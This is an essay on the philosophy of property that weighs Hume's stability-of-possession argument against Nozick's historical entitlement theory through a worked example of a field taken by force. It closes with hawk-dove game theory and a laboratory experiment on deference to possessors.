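# Stability of possession as a reason to respect holdings that began in injustice

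## Possession, title and the problem of unjust origins

Most land was stolen or conquered at some point, as was much else that people now hold by honest purchase or inheritance. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether this undermines present ownership. Some think a holding is only as legitimate as its history, so a field stolen long ago still belongs to the family that lost it. Others, starting with the Scottish philosopher David Hume in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), think present holdings often deserve respect whatever their origin, because people who can count on keeping what they have stop fighting over it and begin to make plans. This stability argument comes up in disputes over tribal land, stolen goods in the hands of innocent buyers, and governments that began in conquest.

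Owners tend to avoid the question of how their property was acquired. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, remarked that however pleased we are with a possession, "we seem afraid to look back to the means by which it was acquired", and he attributed this fear to a possible "defect in our title" (quoted in Davies 2007, *Property*).

### Possession, title and ownership

Possession is actual control of a thing, whether or not the holder has a right to it. Title is the right to a thing under some legal or moral rule, and a person can have it without controlling the thing. A thief who rides off on a bicycle has possession of it, but the woman he took it from still has title. If she lends the bicycle to a friend instead, the friend has possession with her permission, and she keeps the title. Possession is a more artificial notion for land, since nobody can carry a field away.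 Possessing land means occupying it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) explains, and other people have duties to keep off it, not to damage it and, above all, not to push the occupier out.

Ownership is title in its full, ordinary form. On the encyclopedia's analysis, it consists of a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others in and a power to transfer the whole title. An owner can lack part of this, as landowners do where walkers have a "right to roam". The power to transfer matters most for old wrongs, because it lets a stolen thing pass through many hands.

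Courts in the common-law tradition treat title as a matter of degree. In *Hubbard v. Little*, a Massachusetts decision of 1852, Bigelow described bare possession as the first degree of title. A person who merely occupies land may keep it against everyone who cannot show an earlier possession or better evidence of title. If a squatter settles on an absent owner's land and a newcomer throws him off, the squatter can get the land back from the newcomer, though he would lose it to the owner. Rostill (2016), in *Fundamentals of Property Law*, reports that virtually everyone accepts possession as a source of title. The idea is at least as old as *Britton*, a medieval treatise on English law, in which the heir of a man who drove a holder off the land has one kind of property in it, and the holder has a greater kind.

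Courts protect wrongful occupiers against strangers, and few people object. The stability argument is more contentious because its defenders want it to protect occupiers even against the person with the better title.

### One field, sixty years

In year 0 Bram drives Ana's family off a field by force. In year 8 he sells it to Cleo, who does not know about the eviction. In year 40 Cleo's son Dov builds a house on it. In year 60 Ana's granddaughter Eva claims the field, with good documents to support her claim.

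Possession of the field has passed from Ana's family to Bram by force, from Bram to Cleo by sale, and from Cleo to Dov within their family. Cleo is a good-faith purchaser, meaning a buyer who neither knew nor should have known that the seller had no right to sell. Dov is a successor, meaning he holds a wrongly taken thing but had no part in the taking. No one in Ana's family ever sold the field or gave it away.

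Dov's claim to the field is harder to defend than many real ones because Eva's documents show what happened. A common reason for leaving old holdings alone is that nobody can find that out any more. That reason doesn't apply here, so anyone who still wants Dov to keep the field needs another one.

### The historical view

On the historical view, a holding is just if the first holder acquired it justly and every later holder received it justly. Many writers take their account of just acquisition from Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689), in which a person who works on an unowned thing makes it his own, at least if he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. To acquire land, he must till, plant or improve it. The conditions for just acquisition are disputed. Locke doubted whether nomads owned the land they moved across, whereas Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the same century, thought it was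 enough to be the first to occupy a thing without displacing anyone. Suppose that Ana's family passes both tests.

The American philosopher Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, gave the view its exact modern form. For a wholly just world he offered a definition with three clauses, which in plain words come to this:

1. Whoever takes an unheld thing by just means is entitled to it.
2. Whoever receives a thing by just means from someone entitled to it is entitled to it.
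3. Nobody becomes entitled to anything in any other way.

Under these principles, Bram was not entitled to the field, because he did not take an unheld thing and nobody entitled to the field gave or sold it to him. Cleo paid an honest price, but an honest purchase confers entitlement only if the seller was entitled, and Bram was not. Dov received the field from Cleo, so he is not entitled to it either. His house makes no difference, because building on land that someone else holds is neither an acquisition of an unheld thing nor a transfer. A buyer after fifty more scrupulous sales would be in the same position. Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in a proof, which guarantee a true conclusion only if the premises are true. It also makes no difference that Ana's family might have sold willingly if Bram had offered money. Nozick points out that someone who steals is still a thief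 even if his victims could have given him what he took.

The view is very demanding, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If a field changes hands once every 25 years for 2,000 years, and each of the 80 transfers independently has a 99% chance of being just, the chance that all of them are just is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%. At 95% per transfer, it falls below 2%. Real injustices cluster in wars and clearances, so the assumption of independence is unrealistic, but the condition still gets harder to meet with every transfer.

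In *Property and non-ideal theory*, Lovett (2023) argues that if rightful ownership requires a history free of theft, we own almost nothing. If the iron in your car came from land that settlers stole from Australia's first peoples, for example, the iron is theirs. Lovett takes this to refute the requirement in its plain form, since anyone whose laptop a stranger carries out of a coffee shop is sure that the stranger has wronged them, and no theory of property should overturn that certainty. He also rejects two easy repairs. Excusing "a little bit" of theft in a thing's history fails because a thief gains no right by being the only thief in the chain. The passage of time doesn't help by itself either. If people lived for many centuries, and you found out who had stolen your family heirloom long ago, you could still ask for it back.

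His own repair goes through inheritance. A stolen thing belongs to the victim, then to whoever the victim would have left it to, and so on until there is no clear heir or nobody knows who the heir is. At that point it falls out of ownership and someone can acquire it afresh, though not the wrongdoer whose wrong made it available. This rescues a great many present holdings. It doesn't rescue Dov's, because Eva is there with her documents, and provided that Ana's family would have left her the field, it is still hers. (Without Eva, Dov might well own it, though Lovett would add an enforceable duty to compensate people whom such a recent acquisition leaves worse off.)

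Even if Dov is not entitled to the field, it doesn't follow that he must hand it over. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick adds a principle of rectification for holdings gained by theft or fraud, but he leaves its content open. He asks what the beneficiaries of a wrong owe, whether the answer changes when both sides are descendants, and how far back one must go, and he says he knows of no thorough treatment of these questions. He suggests that a society with little historical information might need a rule of thumb, such as making its worst-off group as well off as possible. He thinks this rule may well be implausible, but it shows that rectification could be very different from returning each field to the right granddaughter.

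Locke was less hesitant about heirs. Later in the *Second Treatise of Government*, he imagines a robber who breaks into his house and makes him sign over his estate with a dagger at his throat. The robber gets no title. If the victim cannot obtain justice, his son may sue, and then his grandson, until the family recovers its right. That is almost exactly Eva's position. Locke considers the objection that this "would cause endless trouble", and replies that it causes no more than justice does wherever courts are open to all, since judges punish people who trouble their neighbours without cause. This reply is good where judges can tell sound claims from unsound ones, as they can with Eva's, but much weaker where the records have burned.

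### The stability argument in steps

Hume starts elsewhere, with whatever people happen to hold when they agree to stop fighting, and his rules for settling who holds what take little notice of how they came to hold it. Waldron (2013), in *To Bestow Stability Upon Possession*, describes this account as less morally demanding than Nozick's kind of theory, and less demanding of historical information, though a moral account all the same. Set out in premises, the stability argument runs:

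1. People who cannot tell what is whose will fight and will not plan.
2. A settled rule about who holds what prevents this.
3. Reopening the origins of holdings unsettles the rule.
4. The gain from settlement outweighs the wrong left standing.

Therefore people should respect present holdings.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims about how people behave, and studies of conflict or investment could count for or against them. Premise 4 is a moral claim. The size of the gain is a factual question, but measurement cannot settle how large a benefit to the neighbourhood justifies leaving Eva without her field.

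Premise 1 is the easiest to grant, but it supports Dov less than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the need to avoid conflict shows only that a society should have property rules of some kind. Premise 2 has the same limitation, because people could also settle on the rule "Land goes back to anyone who can prove that a forcible taking cost their family the land". A rule that favours possessors does have one practical advantage, since it is easy to apply. Anyone walking past can see who lives in Dov's house, whereas finding out about Bram takes an archive.

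The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, whose plausibility varies with how many holdings are reopened. According to the encyclopedia's account of Hume, people who set out to disrupt an existing distribution are likely to start an era of conflict in which planning and cooperation become almost impossible. That is believable of a general seizure of land, though it sounds exaggerated for one woman taking a deed to court. But if Eva's success led a hundred other families to search their attics for old deeds, and the people now living on those fields stopped repairing their roofs, premise 3 would begin to look true of her case as well.

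The historical view and the stability argument conflict over premise 4. The gain is spread thinly over everyone who can now plan, while the loss falls on Eva. Some wrongs also seem too grave for any such trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of slavery: when the fighting dies down, some people may possess other people's bodies, and a convention that ratified possession would ratify that too. A slaveholder could assert premises 1 to 3 unchanged, so a defender of the stability argument has to reject premise 4 for slavery and then explain why it holds for fields. But a believer in historical title can still accept some weighing of gains and losses. Locke wanted anyone who took up arms to recover a right, having no court to go to, to be sure that the right was "worth the trouble and cost of the appeal". He left that judgement to the claimant, who would answer to God for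 it, whereas the stability argument leaves it to everyone else.

### What "respect" could mean

"People should respect present holdings" can mean at least three things, which writers on both sides often run together:

- Eva should not seize the field herself.
- The courts should not return it to her.
- Dov's holding is just.

The claim about seizure is the most modest, and the argument supports it best, since armed relatives arriving at Dov's door are the danger premise 1 describes. Someone who believes in historical title can accept it too. Locke, for example, thought a man has a right to retake a horse taken from him by force, but he said that a robbed householder's son should go to court.

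The claim about courts needs further support, because a lawsuit is an orderly procedure and a judgment for Eva would follow a rule that Dov could have known in advance. Anyone who thinks courts should stay out of the dispute must show that lawsuits also do the damage described in premise 3. If this can be shown, Eva loses the field itself, but she may still have a claim to money or to a public acknowledgement of what Bram did.

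If Dov's holding is just, it is hard to see why anyone should owe Eva even compensation for the field. But the four premises do not show that his holding is just. Premise 4 counts against it, because it refers to a wrong left standing, and if the holding were just there would be no such wrong to outweigh. Showing that the holding is just requires a further theory, such as Hume's view that justice in property is itself a product of the convention that stabilises possession, or the claim, known as supersession, that changed circumstances can make an unjustly acquired holding just. Without such a theory, a judge who accepts the stability argument can leave Dov in his house and still order that Eva be paid for the field.

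## Hume's convention for stable possession

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume holds that property exists only where people already follow a shared practice of leaving each other's things alone. On the historical view, by contrast, a person can own a field before there is any society to recognise this. Hume therefore has to explain why anyone would begin to leave other people's things alone, and he does so without assuming that people have rights.

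### From scarcity to a convention

Hume sorts the things we enjoy into three kinds. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind. An attacker can destroy someone's health or strength, but he gains nothing by it. A thief can take possessions such as food and tools and enjoy them as much as the owner did, and there are never enough of them for everyone.

Hume says that in most people the kind affections together outweigh the selfish ones, and he points to household heads who spend most of their money on their wives and children. But we are generous mainly to relatives and friends, and in a large society this does nearly as much damage as greed, since a man who steals grain for his children leaves his neighbour just as hungry as if he had stolen it for himself.

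If either the scarcity or the partiality disappeared, property would be useless. Nobody divides up the air, and affectionate couples share what they have. Panichas (1983), in *Hume's Theory of Property*, argues that Hume could have assumed even less, since generous people with modest wants will still clash if they plan to use the same things.

In Hume's view, our moral feelings do not solve the problem, because they are partial too. For example, we blame a man who puts a stranger before his own family. The only passion strong enough to hold back the love of gain is the love of gain itself, once people notice that they acquire more in a peaceful society than in a free-for-all. Each person then leaves other people's possessions alone on condition that they leave his alone. This is a convention, a regularity that each person follows because others do and because everyone gains when people follow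 it.

Hume's convention for stable possession does not require a promise. He compares it to two men rowing a boat, who pull their oars together without a word of agreement because each relies on the other to pull as well. He thinks that languages and money arose in the same way, and that property could not have been founded on a promise, because promising is itself a convention. According to the course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, each rower likes it best when both row and least when he rows alone. Once both are rowing, neither has a reason to stop, and no state needs to force them.

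The rule about possessions took hold gradually, as people repeatedly saw the consequences of breaking it. *A Defense of Humean Property Theory* (Lindsay 2021) describes how it might spread among neighbours, who at first avoid each other's goods out of prudence, then leave their own things unguarded and find that others copy them. Hume calls the lawless state before the convention "a mere fiction", since every parent has to impose some such rule to keep peace among the children.

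For Hume, ideas of justice, right and property arise only after the convention. Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, reads him as looking for the practical origins of people's attitudes towards property, rather than for a natural relation that makes a thing someone's property, as Locke had done. On this account, a man who drove another off a piece of land before the convention did not steal it. Hume's point is that there was no property yet to violate, and he denies that he is calling such conduct allowable.

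### Who gets what

A convention that possessions should be stable is no use until people know which possessions belong to whom. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume rejects a rule that would give each thing to the person it suits best. One thing may suit several people equally well, and people are so partial in judging what suits whom that the rule would bring back the quarrels the convention exists to end.

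Hume accepts that, on this view, a good man acts justly when he restores a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", although the public loses by it. The loss is worth bearing for the sake of the whole scheme. So neither Dov nor Eva can claim the field by arguing that they farm it well or need it more than the other does. But Hume's just man is giving something back, which suggests that Hume did not expect stability to eliminate restitution.

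When strangers have just agreed to respect possessions and must decide who has what, Hume expects them to settle quickly on letting everyone keep what he already holds. People grow attached to things they have long used and can easily do without things they never had, so they will accept this arrangement more readily than any other. Nobody asks how a holder got his things. Lindsay says openly that the convention ratifies the existing distribution whether it came about "by means fair or foul", and he regards the change "from bandits to barons" as social progress.

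Hume abandons the rule that people keep what they currently possess once society exists. Its usefulness "extends not beyond the first formation of society", he writes, and nothing could do more harm than to go on observing it, because it would rule out restitution and "every injustice wou'd be authoriz'd and rewarded". Mattey points out in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that anyone who took your property would then own it, and you would have no ground for asking for it back. Hume therefore accepts the bare stability argument only for the first formation of society. After that he wants property to be stable, which can require taking a thing from the person who possesses it and returning it to its owner.

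It is hard to say when that occasion is over. Hume admits that societies form "insensibly and by degrees", so there is no founding day. He also allows that people cut off from their old societies may have to form a new one. A conqueror might argue that his victory dissolved the old society and that everyone, himself included, should start again from what they now hold. Hume offers no test here for rejecting this argument, though he says more about conquest when he turns to governments.

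After the founding, four other rules decide who owns what:

- Occupation, or first possession: whoever first takes an unowned thing owns it. People dislike leaving ownership undecided even briefly, and if the first possessor had no claim there would be no reason to favour any later one.
- Prescription: someone who has held a thing for a long time owns it. Hume brings this in for cases where the facts of first possession have become obscure.
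- Accession: an owner also owns lesser things closely joined to what he has, such as the fruit of his garden and the calves of his cattle. Hume's examples include "the work of our slaves", on which he makes no comment.
- Succession: children inherit, because their parents presumably wish it and because people work harder and save more when their families will benefit.

All four rules depend a good deal on chance, so people end up with things they have little use for. In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume therefore lets owners give or sell what they have. He says that letting people seize whatever they judged fit for them "wou'd destroy society", whereas a transfer the owner agrees to gives nobody a reason to fight.

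### Utility or imagination

Hume is unsure why people settled on these rules in particular. In a footnote he grants that most of them serve the public interest, but he suspects that "the more frivolous properties of our thought and conception" did more to establish them, and he lets the reader choose between the two explanations. He thinks that when the mind finds two things already closely related, it likes to add a further relation between them, out of the same love of order that makes people arrange the books in a library. Possessing a thing resembles owning it, so people readily join the two.

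Hume says accession comes from the imagination alone. If a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrel over three bottles of Rhenish, Burgundy and port, an umpire will naturally give each man the wine of his own country (Hume treats port as Spanish). In the same way, the Orkneys seem to go with Great Britain, but nobody supposes that owning the Orkneys gives someone a title to Great Britain.

The imagination does not always settle who owns something. Two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to check whether a city was really deserted. Finding that it was, the messengers raced to claim it, and the slower runner threw his spear into the gate before his rival could reach it. Hume thinks it impossible to say which colony owned the city, because the question "hangs upon the fancy" and the imagination has no exact standard for deciding it. Where two people's property has become mixed and the reasons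 on both sides are equally strong, he leaves the matter to the law of each country.

Hume later gave utility more prominence. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he examines the proposition that public utility is "the sole origin of justice". The *Enquiry* recast parts of the *Treatise* in 1751, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*. Even in the *Enquiry*, as Panichas notes, accession and succession depend mainly on connections in the imagination.

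The two explanations are compatible if public interest explains why people need some fixed rule and imagination explains why they choose these particular rules. Lindsay takes this view and argues that a simple rule that comes readily to mind is worth keeping even if another would work slightly better, and that a morally arbitrary rule can still prevent wasteful fights. But this revives the objection to premise 2 that needing some rule is not a reason to prefer any particular one. Panichas presses a version of this objection against Hume's defence of private property.

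### The field in years 1, 10 and 60

In year 1, Bram has held the field for a year. Ana's family had documents for it, so property already existed when he drove them off, and his present possession gives him no claim to it. On Hume's rules they own the field and should get it back. If the same eviction had happened a few weeks earlier, just before the convention took hold, Bram would own the field because he was the one holding it, and Ana's family could not even say that he had stolen it.

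In year 10, Cleo has had the field for two years. She bought it honestly, but a transfer needs the owner's consent, and Ana's family never gave it. Hume sets no number of years for prescription, but he says in a footnote that present possession cannot outweigh first possession unless it is "long and uninterrupted". Cleo's two years hardly qualify, and neither do the ten she has if she may count Bram's time. So on Hume's view Ana's family still owns the field, as it does on Nozick's.

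By year 60, the two theories give different results. Cleo's family has held the field for 52 years. Eva can prove her case, but Hume does not limit prescription to cases where nobody can establish who held a thing first. He says a title that is clear today will seem doubtful in fifty years, even if someone proves the facts behind it "with the greatest evidence and certainty", because old facts lose their influence on the mind. So on Hume's account, Dov probably owns the field despite Eva's documents. Dov's title is also as real as anyone's, since Hume thinks all property is "the offspring of the sentiments".

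This is a strange argument to put to Eva, whose own sentiments about the field have not faded at all. It is also in tension with Hume's later claim in the *Treatise* that property does not come in degrees. His footnote describes the current possessor's relation to the thing gradually growing stronger as the first possessor's grows weaker. If ownership is all or nothing, the field must have passed from Ana's family to Cleo's at some particular moment between year 10 and year 60, but nothing in anyone's sentiments marks that moment, so a legislature would have to pick the date.

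If Eva does own the ground, Dov's house makes things worse for him. Roman law gave a building to the owner of the soil, so Eva would get the house he built. Hume gives both house and land to the owner of the "most considerable part", which may mean the most valuable, durable or conspicuous part. Dov could therefore answer that the house was worth more than the field under it.

### Waldron's case for Hume, and his doubts

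In his 2013 chapter, Waldron proposes that property theorists pay less attention to Locke and more to Hume. Both philosophers build up from individual holdings rather than starting with a fair pattern for the whole society. Judging by the example of the field, Hume's approach most reduces the need for historical information at the founding, when no history matters, and after very long possession, when little does. In year 10, a judge who follows Hume must find out who drove out whom, just as a judge who follows Nozick must.

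Hume's theory requires so little of a holding's history that it could turn out to be a theory of force under another name. Waldron therefore compares it with a pure theory of force or last occupancy, and argues that Hume's theory, though also undemanding, has some claim to justify holdings. Hume's limit on present possession supports Waldron's argument, because a last-occupancy theory would let Bram keep the field in year 1 and Hume's does not.

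Waldron (1994), in *The Advantages and Difficulties of the Humean Theory of Property*, had also raised doubts. In a passage that Lindsay quotes, he asks why standards of justice and fairness should emerge from an "essentially amoral process". People who stop fighting because neither side can win may acquire a sense of the balance of power, as diplomats do, but that is not yet a sense that each of them has a rightful share.

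Lindsay thinks the theory can meet this doubt. People who keep a rule resent anyone who enjoys its benefits without keeping it, and in time they condemn even thefts that do not affect them. A person who has followed the rules, expecting to enjoy what he holds, can also complain of unfairness if others take it. This explains how people would come to regard Bram's holding at the founding as rightful. Waldron can reply that regarding it as rightful does not make it so. Hume can answer this only because he thinks moral distinctions rest on sentiments like these, and a reader who rejects that part of his philosophy will not be convinced by the answer.

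People who have nothing when the convention begins present another difficulty. Hume says that everyone gains from it, because the lawless state is "infinitely worse" than the worst position in society. Suppose Bram evicts Ana's family from their field a week before the founding, so that they enter society without land. The convention protects whatever they earn or find afterward, but they give up any chance of retaking the field, which might have been a good chance if they had strong cousins nearby. They may still come out ahead, but Bram gains much more, and terms that favor him can be better than war without being the only peaceful terms available.

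Waldron notes that people with more than their fair share benefit from unfair arrangements that entrench their advantage. He also draws on Rousseau's account of how property rights emerged. In Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*, the rich man has most to lose from disorder, so he proposes common rules to protect everyone's possessions. The poor agree and end up worse off.

Lindsay concedes part of this. He says that people resist arrangements whose gains go almost entirely to others, and that a property convention can collapse when it becomes a bad deal for a large enough share of the population. Hume's followers therefore have a reason of their own to leave the dispossessed with something, but that reason is weakest where the dispossessed are few or powerless, as they often are.

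### The sensible knave

Hume's argument compares a world that has the convention with a world that lacks it. A single thief can ignore that comparison, because the convention will survive his theft. The rowing boat is a poor model of his situation, because a man who stops rowing halfway does not reach the other bank, while a thief among honest people enjoys both his own security and his neighbour's goods.

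Hume saw this problem in the conclusion of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he imagines a "sensible knave" who accepts that honesty is a good general rule but takes advantage of all the exceptions. A farmer who moves a boundary stone a few feet on a foggy night is an example, but Bram is not, since his victims saw exactly what he did.

The motives for honesty that Hume describes in the *Treatise* do little to restrain the knave. People first keep the rule out of interest, but in a large society they lose sight of that interest because a single breach no longer causes visible disorder. Other motives then sustain the rule. We sympathise with the victims of injustice and learn to judge ourselves by the same standard, parents and politicians encourage us, and anyone who cares about his reputation has reason to leave other people's property alone. The knave protects his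 reputation by acting when fog hides him, and Hume himself calls sympathy with the public interest "too weak to controul our passions".

In the *Enquiry*, Hume doubts that any argument would convince the knave. If a man's heart does not rebel against the knave's reasoning, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we can expect him to behave accordingly. Hume adds that the knave gives up peace of mind and satisfaction with his own conduct, which honest people enjoy, for trinkets. He also observes that people who mean to cheat only moderately and in secret tend to give in to some larger temptation and ruin themselves.

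The warning about ruin is sensible but applies only to careless knaves, and the appeal to peace of mind works only on people who already have honest feelings. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that sympathy with the public interest can move people strongly enough. Lindsay reports this doubt and partly shares it, finding it odd that Hume thinks we need justice because we have so little sympathy with strangers, but then relies on sympathy with a large public made up mostly of strangers. Ken Binmore, a theorist of bargaining and social norms who credits Hume with explaining cooperation, bases compliance on long-run self-interest instead. But he expects people to unlearn moral norms that do not serve their aims, given enough time and incentive, and a successful knave looks like someone who has done so.

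Lindsay describes two other possibilities. On Stephen Darwall's reading of Hume, concern for the public interest leads people to treat the rules as binding, and they then stop weighing each opportunity for theft on its merits. The other possibility is that people are disposed to return cooperation and to punish cheats even when this leaves them worse off, which researchers call strong reciprocity. Lindsay suggests that reciprocity could produce steadier compliance because it does not require anyone to judge whether property rules serve the public. For example, a farmer may leave his neighbour's boundary stone alone because the neighbour has always left his alone.

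Neither account gives the knave a reason to be honest. If they are right, a convention can survive a few knaves as long as most people are unlike them, and that is enough to keep possession settled. Reciprocity is also a weaker motive for people whom the rules have failed to protect. Ana's family left Bram's land alone, but he did not leave theirs alone, so Eva may feel that she owes the present holder of her family's field very little, although neither Cleo nor Dov drove anyone off it.

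## A model of why people defer to possessors

Hume relied on moral feeling to explain why people stay honest once society grows large. But animals, which have no courts or sense of justice, often leave a territory or a mate to whichever animal already has it. The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker explained this with a simple game in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). Economists later used the same game to explain why people respect possession even without a state to enforce it.

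### Hawks, doves and possessors

Two players meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove puts on a display but retreats if the other attacks. The loser of a fight pays a cost C. Take V = 4 and C = 6:

- Two hawks fight. Each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, so each averages -1.
- A hawk that meets a dove gets 4, and the dove gets 0.
- Two doves settle the matter without a fight. Each has an even chance of the prize, so each averages 2.

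Neither a population of doves nor a population of hawks would last, because a single hawk among doves gets 4 while they get 2, and a single dove among hawks gets 0 while they get -1. Maynard Smith and Parker show that, when C exceeds V, behaviour settles where each player plays hawk with probability V/C, here two-thirds. Four encounters in nine then end in a fight, and the average payoff is only 2/3.

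Now suppose that one of the two already has the prize when they meet, and both know it. Players can then follow a new strategy, which biologists call "bourgeois", of fighting if in possession and yielding if not. Two bourgeois players never fight, and if each is the possessor half the time, each averages a payoff of 2.

A lone hawk among bourgeois players does worse than they do. When it has the prize, the other player yields and the hawk gets 4, just as a bourgeois player would. When it is the intruder, the possessor fights back and the hawk averages -1, so it averages 1.5 overall. A lone dove gets nothing as an intruder and averages only 2 as a possessor because it will not fight for what it has, so it averages 1 overall. So nobody gains by abandoning the convention while everyone else keeps it.

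A payoff table from the University of Maryland has the general formulas, which give these results for a player surrounded by bourgeois players:

| Player | Formula | V = 4, C = 6 | V = 6, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hawk | 3V/4 - C/4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Dove | V/4 | 1 | 1.5 |

A hawk behaves differently from a bourgeois player only when it is the intruder. It then averages (V - C)/2, while the bourgeois player gets 0. The hawk does worse exactly when C is greater than V, so the convention holds if losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth.

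With V = 6 and C = 4, the condition fails. An intruder who attacks gains 1 on average, so a hawk averages 3.5 while the others average 3, and more and more players learn to attack. When everyone fights, each player averages 1. They would all prefer the 3 they had before, but a player who goes back to yielding while the others fight does worse. A state could restore the convention by punishing attackers enough to make attacking worse than yielding.

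The condition is most likely to fail for people in desperate positions. Maynard Smith and Parker expect more fighting where the loser has little chance of finding a territory elsewhere, though they admit that the evidence for this is unclear. Male red grouse without a territory usually die in winter, for example, yet they cannot explain why the birds have not become ever more aggressive. Alan Grafen pointed out that players who always end up as intruders eventually have no reason to respect the convention, which he called the "desperado effect". With the numbers above, even a permanent intruder does better to yield, since a payoff of 0 is better than -1. But if Ana's family has no other land and little left to lose, V is higher for them and C is lower, so they may well fight.

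### Sugden's account of property

Robert Sugden, the economist who doubted that sympathy could sustain Hume's convention, adapted the game to people by replacing reproductive success with whatever people want, and natural selection with learning from experience, according to Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti's *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (2020). They see the bourgeois strategy as the modern version of Hume's convention.

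For Sugden, a convention is one of several stable ways for people to behave, any of which would have worked if people had happened upon it. In *Spontaneous order*, Collins (2013) retells his example of two cars approaching each other on a road. If both move to the left or both move to the right, they pass safely, and neither driver has a reason to do anything else. Both drivers choosing at random is also an equilibrium, though they will then collide half the time.

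Property can begin from an equally slight accident. Suppose that V = 4 and C = 6, and that possessors happen to fight back a little more than two-thirds of the time. Intruders then do better to yield than to attack. As more intruders yield, fighting for one's possessions becomes safer, so more possessors do it, and still more intruders learn to yield. Sugden, quoted in Crawford (2022), observes that a society can be ordered without anyone imposing the order.

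This account assumes less about human nature than Hume's, because even a selfish player has enough reason to keep the rule. It works well for a robber who has to face the possessor. But Hume's sensible knave steals without meeting anyone, so he never risks C and gains whatever the size of V.

### What the model implies about Bram

In this model, the reverse rule, under which possessors yield and intruders fight, is just as stable as respect for possession. Two players who follow it never fight each other, and each averages 2 if each is the possessor half the time. Against players who follow it, a hawk averages 1.5 and a dove 1. A bourgeois player averages only 0.5, because he and his opponent either both fight or both yield.

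Maynard Smith and Parker found that any difference between the players can settle the contest if both can see it. Suppose that players are permanently red or blue, and that red always wins against blue. A blue player who resists a red one gets -1 and one who yields gets 0, so blue players always yield to red, and the rule survives even though they never win these contests. A defender of caste could truthfully call such a convention stable, so a rule's stability doesn't show that it is fair.

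This is because only fights change the average payoff in this game. In each encounter, someone gets a prize worth 4, and someone loses 6 if there is a fight, so players average 2 minus 3 times the share of encounters that end in fights. Who gets the prize doesn't affect the average, so it is the same whether Ana's family or Bram keeps the field peacefully.

Under a rule based only on present possession, Bram breaks the convention the day he attacks, and the next day the same rule requires Ana's family to yield to him. For this reason, Hume confined that rule to the founding of society.

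A first-possession rule gives a different result. If people fight for what they were first to hold and yield otherwise, Ana's family fights and Bram yields, and nobody has a reason to break the rule while others follow it. But the rule works only if both sides know who was there first. In *Asymmetric games*, Maynard Smith (2012) requires both contestants in such games to know for certain which role they occupy.

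Maynard Smith and Parker report what happens when this condition fails. Males of a Californian swallowtail butterfly occupy hilltops, and a newcomer normally retreats when the occupant challenges him. A researcher named Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark in between. When he released both on the same day after two weeks, they fought a long and damaging contest. Similarly, a male hamadryas baboon who has spent only fifteen minutes watching another male bond with a female will leave the pair alone. But if researchers remove a male from his troop, other males take over his females, and he has to fight for them when he returns.

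Bram and Ana's family are like the two butterflies, since each side can think of itself as the owner. Suppose a first-possession rule leaves both sides sure of their claim in one encounter in ten, and they fight each time. Using the numbers above, players then average 1.7. If this happens in four encounters in nine, they average 2/3, the same as with no rule. In year 1 the whole village remembers whose field it was, so first possession should work almost as well as present possession. By year 60, how well it works may depend on Eva's documents.

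### Why possession and not its opposite

Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers on animal contests, which found 84 species that respect possession and only one that follows the reverse rule. The simple game doesn't explain this difference, so biologists and economists have proposed several reasons for it.

One explanation for deferring to possessors is that if they had to yield to each new arrival instead, nobody would keep anything long enough to benefit from it. Possession may also help a player win fights. Another explanation is that possessors value a thing more than intruders do. An animal that knows where the food is in its territory would have to learn this again elsewhere, and people generally mind losing what they have more than they enjoy gaining the same thing. Eswaran and Neary, in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, argue that humans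 evolved an innate sense of ownership and that the law codifies it. A holder with this sense fights harder, and rivals learn to leave him alone.

These explanations give the stability argument a reason to prefer possession to other rules, which the bare game lacks. They favour Dov more than Bram. Dov has lived on the field and built a house there, while Eva has never had it, so he is probably more attached to it. In year 1 Ana's family still feel the loss of a field they worked until recently, and it is hard to believe that Bram values it more after a year than they do.

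### Possession in the laboratory

It is hard to observe people in a world without property law, so economists have tried to create one in the laboratory. Fabbri and colleagues had 474 people, mostly students, play the hawk-dove game at a university in Rome. They played 30 rounds in groups of six, with a new partner from the group each round. The prize was 50 tokens, worth one euro, and losing a fight cost 100 tokens. If both players chose dove, they split the prize at a small cost. The instructions never mentioned property or possession.

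The researchers varied what happened before each contest. In some groups one player received the tokens at random, and in others a player earned them, either by moving the most sliders on a screen to the right position in a minute or by being the first to find a hidden code. In two other versions, nobody had the tokens beforehand, but one player got a colour label, either at random or for finding the code. In these colour versions, "holder" means the player whose label the researchers treated as equivalent to possession. The percentages below are rough conversions of the paper's regression estimates for a typical player.

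| Before the contest | Holders who fought | Rivals who attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for moving sliders | 73% | 32% |
| Tokens for finding a code | 67% | 42% |
| Colour for finding a code | 61% | 31% |
| Tokens at random | 57% | 36% |
| Colour at random | 54% | 52% |

If everyone had followed the convention, the holders' column would read 100% and the rivals' 0%. People came closest when a player had worked for the tokens, but even then rivals attacked about a third of the time. A random colour produced no convention in most groups, although in theory it should work as well as possession. None of the three versions with possession led players to the reverse rule.

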